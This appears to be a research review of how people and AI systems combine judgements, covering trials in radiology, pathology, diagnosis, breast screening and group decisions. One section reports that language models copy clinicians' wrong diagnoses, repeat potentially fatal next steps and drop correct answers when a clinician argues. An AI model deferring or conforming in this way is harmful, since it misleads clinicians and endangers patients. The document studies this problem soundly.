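Juniors were happier with the process when the AI raised its own objections, but they did not feel any safer. When the AI relayed their messages instead, they were less happy with the process and felt less safe, although they wrote somewhat longer messages. Several juniors had expected their views to count for more coming from the AI, and felt intimidated when the seniors dismissed them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The relayed objections were sincere, but the seniors couldn't know that. Nemeth and colleagues had found sincere dissent valuable because a person was prepared to stand behind it, and this was lost when the objections were presented as the AI's own.

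Only 12 juniors tried each version. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports similar gains in satisfaction from counterarguments in 12 groups. The juniors' safety ratings with counterarguments have the same average and spread in both papers, so the earlier paper probably describes half of the same experiment rather than a replication. Their ratings without AI differ, but the later paper's figure also covers the juniors in the other 12 groups.

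Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the AI improved decisions, because the tasks had no correct answers against which to measure accuracy, overreliance or shared error. About 80% of final choices followed the seniors' preference, so a junior's satisfaction can evidently rise even when the group usually does what the seniors want.

### An AI facilitator for groups

The largest reported improvement comes from a trial in which the AI had no answer of its own. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group chose the best of three candidates for a university post. The task was a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best candidate only if its members share what they know. Each candidate had ten ratings. All members saw four, and each member also saw two that nobody else had.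 The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. Before the discussion, each member's information pointed to a different candidate.

The researchers randomly assigned the groups to have no facilitator, a facilitator that messaged each member privately or one that messaged the whole group. The facilitator was GPT-5, which read the discussion and judged whether one of three kinds of message would help. It could summarise what people had said, encourage a quiet member to contribute or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best and had access only to the ratings that members mentioned. After at least five minutes of discussion, members voted separately and received a bonus if all three chose the best candidate.

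Groups reached a correct consensus 32.6% of the time without a facilitator and 56.5% of the time with either kind of facilitator (p = 0.022 for each, and 0.009 when combined). The paper also gives odds ratios for unanimous votes, whether right or wrong, which can be used to work out the other votes.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
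| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Total groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The facilitator's main effect was to help groups agree. Among groups that reached a unanimous decision, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with private messages and 68% with group messages. Some groups that would otherwise have remained split agreed on the best candidate, while a smaller number agreed on a wrong one. This is useful when a group has to decide unanimously. It is less clear that individual members judged the candidates much better, because a group counts as a failure even if two of its three members chose correctly.

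Groups with a facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement, after adjusting for how much they talked. This is odd if devil's advocacy was responsible, because a devil's advocate is supposed to stop groups from agreeing too soon. The summaries may be a better explanation, since almost every participant with a facilitator saw one. Devil's-advocate messages reached 56% of those with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one, and encouragement to speak reached 22% and 59%. The trial did not test the three kinds of message separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from devil's advocacy.

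The evidence that groups shared more information is mixed. They mentioned an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate without a facilitator, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with group messages. Only the increase with group messages was statistically significant, in a one-sided test, yet both kinds of facilitator improved results equally. Groups with private messages spent less time repeating facts that everyone already had. Participants preferred the facilitator that sent group messages on seven of eight survey questions, and neither kind made the task feel more demanding. The trial did not measure reliance, because the AI made no recommendations that people could accept or reject.

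For the same reason, Córdova and colleagues could not measure how closely people's errors correlated with the AI's. The group members also did not start with a shared bias, because the task gave each a reason to prefer a different candidate and one already leaned towards the best. The researchers suggest trying a group whose members all begin with the same wrong favourite, which would be a harder test. It would also be a better test of devil's advocacy, because nobody in the group would be likely to raise the objection unprompted.

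## Advice before or after the person judges

An AI adviser can recommend an answer before or after the person has formed one. In an advice-first design, the person sees the case and the model's answer together, then decides. In a judge-first design, the person studies the case alone, records a provisional answer, sees the model's answer, and then keeps or changes their own.

Seeing the advice first can anchor people. Suppose a forecaster would have put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 60%, and a model puts it at 80%. After seeing the model's figure, the forecaster may think mostly of reasons to expect a cut and arrive at 66%. If they treat this as their own view and average it with the model's figure, they will answer 73%, rather than the 70% they would have reached by making their estimate before seeing the advice. The advice has then moved them 65% of the way from 60% to 80%, although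 they believe they gave it half the weight.

Having the person judge first preserves their independent estimate of 60% and the evidence behind it. But people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. They may also show it to the model, which may then copy it.

| Design | Is the person's first answer independent? | Is the model's answer independent? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | No | Yes | The person copies the model |
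| Judge first, model sees the answer | Yes | No | The model copies the person |
| Judge first, model doesn't see the answer | Yes | Yes | The person rejects good advice |

### Measuring how much people adopt advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

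A forecaster who moves from 60% to 70% after seeing advice of 80% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of 0.54.

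The formula works badly when the initial estimate is close to the advice. If someone starts at 60%, sees advice of 61% and settles on 65%, the weight is 5. If the initial estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers often discard such cases or trim the weights to between 0 and 1, and these choices affect the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight of advice from a personal AI was 0.41 after such adjustments. It was 0.55 when the researchers fitted one weight to all the rounds, which gives more influence to rounds in which the forecast and the advice were far apart.

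When people choose from a fixed set of answers, researchers look at cases where the person and the model initially disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI models at once, measures how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and how often people who start with a correct answer keep it when the AI is wrong. A design that only makes people more stubborn will lower the first rate and raise the second.

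None of these measures works for an advice-first design, because the person never gives an initial answer. Researchers instead compare an advice-first group with a judge-first group on how often final answers match the model's.

People can agree more with a model and also make better decisions. If a forecaster and a model are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight of advice is 0.5. This halves the forecaster's squared error, but it also raises the correlation between the forecaster's errors and the model's from 0 to 0.71. A weight of 0.3 raises the correlation to only 0.39, but it reduces the squared error by only 42%. A trial of when to give advice therefore has to measure accuracy as well as agreement.

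### Radiologists who judged first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) was an early test of when to show AI advice to experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those with at least 60% confidence. Eleven radiologists saw this advice immediately, and eight saw it only after making provisional diagnoses.

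The advice-first radiologists reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% for the judge-first radiologists. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a comparison around the AI's 60% threshold for flagging gave stronger evidence of anchoring. The AI gave almost the same probability to findings just above and just below the threshold, yet a flag made advice-first radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding, compared with 11 points for judge-first radiologists.

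After seeing the advice, the judge-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and only 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Revisions account for only about 4 of the 65 percentage points above. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, so they probably rejected a lot of correct advice. Judging first did not take them longer, but they rated the AI as less useful than the advice-first group did.

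Anchoring made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 91% for radiologists who saw the advice first and 90% for those who judged first. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was right about these, radiologists were right 96% of the time if they saw the advice first and 94% if they judged first. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% and 66% of the time, respectively. At these rates, judging first would be more accurate only if the AI was wrong on more than a third of findings. That threshold is a very rough estimate because the study had so few radiologists.

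The study also could not detect errors that most radiologists share, because it used the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer rather than an independent standard such as a biopsy.

The AI's flags had less influence on radiologists when the findings were critical to the animal's health. Of the non-critical findings that the AI flagged, radiologists who saw the advice first reported 76%, while those who judged first reported 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into diagnosing critical findings.

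### Requiring thought before advice

Asking for a provisional answer is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Others show the advice only on request or delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such features with non-experts in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Fogliato and colleagues, people who had to decide first relied less on wrong advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) add that the features that reduced overreliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

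Other experiments with non-experts found smaller effects. Fogliato and colleagues report that their own earlier experiment found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy, and that Green and Chen found only marginal gains in accuracy from asking for a prediction first.

Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 participants to judge whether an AI's draft of a piece of writing was ready. All except a control group first had to answer short questions about the AI's plan for the piece. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed, but this reduced overreliance less. Combining the two kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone. These questions can make people more critical, but they don't preserve independent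 judgement, because people see the AI's plan before answering.

The best evidence for judging first comes from an experiment with physicians. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025), Yin, Ngiam and colleagues compared advice given with the clinical information, advice given after an initial diagnosis, and no advice. Physicians who judged first were the most accurate, and those without advice the least. Judging first also made physicians better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

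The radiologists, by contrast, hardly ever changed their minds. One possible reason is that the physicians thought aloud as they worked and could examine the AI's reasoning, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores for 33 findings per X-ray. Someone who has already studied a case can judge an argument about it, but has little reason to reconsider because of a score alone.

### How strongly advice pulls people

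Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The average error fell from 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 when they had only 10 seconds per image, compared with 0.41 without a time limit. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

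The smaller average error did not lead to better decisions about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, which requires 25%. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. Among 560 estimates made with the AI, experts followed it from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times.

Some of those changes would probably have happened without the AI. Every expert worked alone first, and nobody repeated the task without advice, so the study can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary variation between two readings of the same image. The weight of 0.44 may also be too high. An expert's second reading would tend to be closer to a reasonably accurate AI's estimate even if the expert never saw that estimate, because the reading and the estimate both depend on the true percentage.

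Advice can also change whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, they declined 36% of the time without AI, but only 6% when they could ask for its advice. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

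Another of the experiments also measured confidence. Without money at stake, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones made them ask for advice less often, and accuracy with AI rose to 17%. They still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. The effect was similar in the experiment that showed advice automatically instead of on request. When no money was at stake, people in that experiment declined to answer 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it.

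A person who says "I don't know" warns others that the case needs checking. If wrong advice leads that person to answer confidently instead, the case looks like one on which a person and a model agree. The size of the accuracy loss is specific to these experiments, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the advice was wrong. They also did not test whether people would still admit ignorance if they had to answer before seeing the advice. Asking people to answer first would keep a record of their original uncertainty, even if they changed their answers afterwards.

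### Having enough time to think

Judging first helps only if people have enough time to do it properly. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, randomly assigned 393 people to different periods of access to GPT-4o. Participants wrote an essay on whether a city should accept a company's settlement offer in a water-contamination dispute. Participants and the model worked from the same seven documents. The essay score counted valid arguments and good use of sources, and subtracted points for errors and repetition.

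| Access to GPT-4o | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better, although none of the differences between groups was significant on its own. The evidence that the effect of timing depends on the time available is much stronger (p < 0.001).

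Early access to the model seems to have led people to come up with fewer ideas of their own. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the model's responses. People who started without the model made about two more such arguments when they had 30 minutes than when they had 10. People who had the model from the start made at most 0.3 more, even if they lost access after 10 minutes and worked alone for the remaining 20.

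Among people given 30 minutes, those who consulted the model at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than those with no access, though both groups made about the same number of arguments. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 with no access. Some people who had argued only against the offer added points in its favour after consulting the model. The task had no correct decision, so these scores measure the quality of the reasoning rather than accuracy.

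Early help may be more useful when it supplies facts that people lack. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), a chatbot gave teams critical information for a product-development decision. Teams that received it in the first half of their discussion made better decisions than teams that received it in the second half. A designer could therefore show people new evidence early and withhold the model's recommendation until they have made their own judgment.

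### The diagnosis trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs directly. The 70 clinicians, almost all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Doctors scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

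The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The 27 clinicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted in both the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. In both groups, the AI could also compare its views with the clinician's, listing agreements and disagreements and criticising each diagnosis.

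Average scores were 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with conventional resources alone. Both AI groups scored significantly higher than the conventional group. The difference between the two orders was not significant (3.0 percentage points in favour of AI first, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Neither AI group outscored the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

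Clinicians in the AI-first group did score higher than those in the AI-second group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient's care. The difference was 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

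Anchoring on the AI could explain that advantage, since the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and anchoring would usually have helped them. The AI also failed to show its comparison of the two opinions in 10% of AI-second cases, which may also have contributed. The advantage could also be due to chance, since it was one of several secondary results and the researchers randomised sessions of up to five people rather than individual clinicians.

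Clinicians in the AI-second group revised some of their first answers after seeing the AI's analysis, which raised their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The 75% score for conventional resources comes from this group's initial answers, so a small part of the improvement could be due to looking at each case again.

The AI's "second opinion" was often not independent of the clinician's. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the six patient descriptions. In the AI-second group, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own analysis in 48% of cases. To estimate how often this would happen if the AI had not seen the clinician's answers, they compared the AI's analyses from the AI-first group with diagnoses that AI-second clinicians had made for the same patients. All three matched in 3% of cases.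 Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had seen the clinician's answers and in 24% when it had not.

This happened even though the instructions told the AI to analyse the case before considering the clinician's views. A language model bases its analysis on its whole input, which here included the clinician's diagnoses. Telling the model to ignore them may reduce their influence, but only leaving them out guarantees an independent analysis. A few AI-second clinicians did not follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers, which would have given them the independent opinion the design was meant to provide.

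### When the model has seen the person's answer

A copied answer can give people false confidence. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis. A model that has not been shown the doctor's diagnosis lists it 80% of the time when the doctor is right and 20% when the doctor is wrong. If the model lists it, the doctor can reasonably become 90% sure. Suppose instead that the model is shown the diagnosis and copies it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have left it out. The model then lists it 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 60% when the doctor is wrong. Agreement should make the doctor only 78% sure, but a doctor who thinks the model produced its list independently will still be 90% sure.

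Members of the same research group then measured this copying in newer models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 published medical cases. Each model diagnosed the patient alone and then after seeing a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. The reasoning included the correct diagnosis among several possibilities in one version and omitted it in another.

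When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often, on average, than they did alone. When the clinician's list omitted it, the models included it 5.4 points less often. This drop varied widely by model and was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it.

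Much of the gain from good input may come from the models repeating a diagnosis that the clinician had already listed, which adds little to the joint decision. The losses occur when the clinician has missed the diagnosis and most needs an independent opinion. The models' average score can therefore overstate the benefit to the joint decision. If half of all clinicians gave good input and half gave bad, that average would rise by 7.5 points.

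Lopez and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on cases from the earlier trial, with and without the clinician's answers. At least three of its diagnoses matched the clinician's in 8.3% of runs without those answers and 79.4% of runs with them. This supports the earlier evidence of copying, because the model and cases were the same in both conditions.

When a clinician's list included next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, the models also repeated an average of 32.1% of them in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5.3%, but removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that the models had repeated from good input.

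A simpler remedy was to add a sentence saying the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. In tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the accuracy lost to bad input, and the models still benefited from good input. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

A model that starts with an independent answer may also give it up when someone argues with it. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it changed its answer only 26% to 28% of the time. A model's agreement at the end of a discussion is weak evidence that the person is right, particularly if the model tends to accept any argument.

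For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's diagnosis before entering the clinician's reasoning. Software can send only the case to the model, store the model's answer, and reveal it after the clinician has recorded their own. Neither first answer can then influence the other, and both remain on record if either is revised in discussion. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so their trial can't show whether a truly independent second opinion would have done better than AI first.

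In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians saw fixed suggestions from GPT-5 rather than having a conversation with it. They rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestions. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone, so the advice closed only about half the gap between unaided clinicians and GPT-5.

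## Combining independent judgements by a fixed rule

The clinicians in the nephrology trial kept many wrong answers after seeing better ones. A fixed rule avoids this by using a vote or formula to combine two separate judgements into a decision, so nobody chooses whether to accept advice.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analysed a simple rule of this kind for questions with two possible answers:

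1. A person and a model judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, judges the case and breaks the tie.

The final answer is always one that at least one person chose independently, which matters where the law requires human approval.

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the model. If all errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer in three situations: the first person and the model are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees, or only the model is right and the second person agrees with it. Its accuracy is therefore

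*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

For people who are right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time, this is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%. A majority vote of three such people would be right 78.4% of the time. The tree also takes less human work. The first person and the model disagree on 38% of cases, so it uses an average of 1.38 people per case, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that calls on the third person only to break ties.

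The decision differs from the model's answer only when both people choose the other answer. Two people who are each right 70% of the time are right in 84% of the cases where they agree (0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)). Letting them overrule the model therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right less than 84% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the tree would score 88.9%, about 6 points worse than the model alone.

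### What shared errors do to the rule

Now suppose there are some cases that everyone, including the model, gets wrong. In the table, overall accuracy stays at 70% for people and 80% for the model, and errors on all other cases are independent.

| Cases that everyone gets wrong | Error correlation between person and model | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of three people voting |
|---|---|---|---|
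| None | 0 | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| 15% | 0.54 | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 78.75% | 76.6% |

In the last row, the model is right on every case outside the shared 20%, and people are right on 87.5% of those cases. The first person and the model agree on the wrong answer in 20 of every 100 cases, so nobody consults the second person. They disagree on another 10, all of which the model gets right. The second person agrees with the first on an average of 1.25 of these, so the tree is right on 78.75% of all cases, below the model's 80%.

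The tree outperforms the model alone until the shared failures reach about 17% of cases, so moderate correlation does not make the rule useless.

Errors that people share also matter. Suppose the model's errors are independent of either person's, but the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.29. When the first person is wrong, the second is then right only 50% of the time instead of 70%. The tree's accuracy falls to 79%, again below the model's, because the second person too often repeats a mistake that the model avoided.

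Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the model alone on all six datasets. On five of them, people's answers were more closely correlated with other people's than with the model's.

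### Compared with showing people the advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with ordinary AI advice. They reanalysed 10 datasets from earlier experiments, containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, identifying fake hotel reviews and judging news headlines.

The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though the credible interval for the difference included zero in four of them. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% credible interval 3.73 to 5.27). This is higher than the simple average of the ten gains, about 3.4 points, probably because larger datasets count for more. One dataset, on criminal rearrest, supplied 1,983 of the 3,220 cases.

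The two arrangements differed most when the person and the model initially disagreed, which happened in about a third of cases.

| Who was right at first | Cases per 100 | Final answer right after advice | Final answer right after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 21 | 34% | 71% |
| Only the person | 13 | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answers, whether the model was right or wrong. When the model disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers chose the same answer as a correct model 71% of the time. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend and only needs to be able to solve the problem.

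The tree did worse when the model was wrong. Tie-breakers rejected the model's answer in only 47% of these disputes, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. If errors were independent, tie-breakers would be equally accurate in both rows of the table. Their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower when the model was wrong, even though the first person had got those cases right, so evidently many people made errors on the same cases as the model.

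The tree settled about 21 of the 34 disputed cases correctly, compared with 17.5 for people with advice. Always siding with the model would also have settled 21 correctly, so on average the tie-breakers added little to what the model could have achieved alone. Most of the improvement over advice came from ending people's reluctance to accept correct answers. At these rates, the tree beats advice when the model is right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

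The tree's decisions also shared more of the model's errors than the advised people's decisions did. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than the advised people when the model was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. This happened because the model's answer counted as a vote, even though no one had copied it. The tree therefore keeps people's judgements independent but does not make the final decision more independent of the model.

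### How fair the comparison is

Berger and colleagues took answers that people had given without AI, paired them in every possible combination, and worked out what the tree would have decided. Nobody in these experiments used the tree, so people might behave differently in a real system. For example, the first person might take less care if they knew that someone else would settle disagreements.

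The tree also uses two human judgements in disputed cases, while the advice arrangement uses one. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (The paper gives the lower figure as 22%, but its detailed results show 20% for one dataset.) Some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements separate. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to consult in disputed cases.

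The tree's performance depends on the tie-breaker's skill. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the tree outperformed advice when the tie-breaker had average or high skill, but did 1 to 3.3 points worse when the tie-breaker was among the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore have junior staff judge first and reserve its best specialists for disputes. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the researchers ranked people by their unaided accuracy and also used unaided answers as the tie-breaks, so someone who made lucky guesses would have looked like a skilled tie-breaker.

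Explaining the advice usually did not close the gap. Across 16 versions of advice with explanations or other information about the model, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three exceptions came from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. A tie-breaker who is right 51% of the time is hardly better than a coin toss, and people did better by accepting more of the model's answers.

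### Tie-breaks in breast screening

UK breast screening already works in a similar way. Two people read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements, a process called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google model on past mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from a group of 22 readers then arbitrated the disputed cases.

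After arbitration, the version with AI detected 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two human readers. The detection rates look low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI version needed 46% fewer initial readings but 53% more arbitrations, and the researchers estimate that it would reduce total reading time by about 40%.

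The AI had flagged many cancers that people missed, but arbitrators rejected most of these flags. Of the cancers that women developed between screenings, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4%, while either of two human readers had flagged 15.4%. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. In total, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom had cancers that the original screening had not detected.

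The arbitrators often had good reasons to overrule the AI. They correctly dismissed 73.8% of its 3,124 false alarms. Among the cancers where they overruled the AI, 84 had a known location, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong places. But when people settle the disputes, errors that people share can get back into the final decision.

Unlike tie-breakers in the confirmation tree, these arbitrators could see the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion, so the study cannot show what a blind tie-break would have achieved. A blind tie-break might have caught even fewer of these cancers, since human readers had missed most of them without help. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which tested AI in live screening, one radiologist plus AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial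 Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

### Weighting each judgement by confidence

The confirmation tree treats a guess and a near-certainty alike. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, instead give more weight to confident answers. For a choice between options A and B, their formula first adds up the evidence:

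evidence = *b*₀ + *b*ₕ*x*ₕ + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ.

Here *x*ₕ is the person's confidence, counted as positive if they chose A and negative if they chose B, and *x*ₘ is the same for the model. The researchers fit the weights *b* to past cases with known answers, so a party gets a larger weight if it is accurate and its confidence is informative. The probability that A is right is 1/(1 + e^(−evidence)).

Suppose *b*₀ is 0, the person's weight is 1 and the model's is 2. If the person chooses A with confidence 0.9 and the model chooses B with confidence 0.3, the evidence is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and A has a 57% chance of being right. If the person's confidence were 0.4, the evidence would be −0.2 and the decision would switch to B.

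Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on BrainBench, where the task is to identify which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract reports the real result. They used 503 judgements by 171 experts and three of Meta's Llama 2 models, which were more accurate than the experts. The experts were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low and 82% when it was high. Adding an expert's judgement improved every combination of one, two or three models.

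When the formula ignored confidence, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. On a second task, identifying objects in distorted photographs, adding a person helped even without confidence ratings. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they compare teams that share many members. Yáñez and colleagues chose not to use the strongest models available, and they expect people to add less as models improve.

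Combining judgements by a fixed rule can reduce accuracy even when each party's confidence is well calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. Suppose a person is 90% sure on 50 cases and gets 45 right, and is 60% sure on another 50 and gets 30 right. A model is 70% sure on all 100 and gets 70 right. A rule that follows whoever is more confident uses the person's answers on the first 50 cases and the model's on the rest. If the model is right on all of the first 50 but only 20 of the others, the rule gets 45 + 20 = 65 right, compared with 75 for the person and 70 for the model.

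Past cases with known answers can reveal such patterns, but the patterns are useful only if future cases are similar. In Shi and colleagues' oversight data, confidence was also a poor guide to whose answer to use.

### Cases that both get wrong

Keeping the judgements separate prevents advice-induced correlation but does not reduce prior error correlation. The averages in *Beyond AI advice* imply that the first person and the model were both wrong in roughly 10 of 100 cases. On a two-option question, they would agree in those cases, and the tree would accept their wrong answer without consulting anyone else. The confidence formula can make this worse, because when both are confident in the same wrong answer, it gives that answer even higher confidence.

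Reviewing some cases where the person and the model agree could catch a few of these errors. One of the two screening centres in the study by Warren and colleagues did this for mammograms that both readers had flagged, which can catch shared false alarms but not cancers that both readers missed. Byun and Wilder suggest that people and models may need more fundamental changes, possibly early in a model's training, before they can reliably do better together.

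## Training on correct answers rather than human opinion

Developers can reduce how often a person and a model independently reach the same wrong answer by changing the training target, the answer counted as right in each training example. When the target is human consensus, training rewards the model for repeating mistakes most people make.

### What more raters can and can't remove

A label is the answer attached to a training example. When a person supplies it and the question is numerical, it has three parts:

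label = truth + shared bias + individual noise.

If the shared bias is *b* and each rater's noise is independent with variance σ², the average of *n* labels has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Suppose raters overestimate demand for a product by 10 units on average, and individual noise typically moves each estimate another 20 units up or down.

| Raters per case | Squared error from bias | Squared error from noise | Typical error |
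|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 100 | 16 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 10.2 |

Agreement between raters is a poor check for errors they share. The averages of two separate groups of 100 raters would typically differ by only about 3 units, even though both averages would be about 10 units too high.

Suppose the raters and a forecaster all overestimate a quantity by 10, and the forecaster averages their own estimate with a model's. A model trained on the raters' consensus is also 10 too high, so the average is still 10 too high. With an unbiased model, the average is only 5 too high. Even if the forecaster gave the unbiased model a weight of only 0.3, the error would fall to 7.

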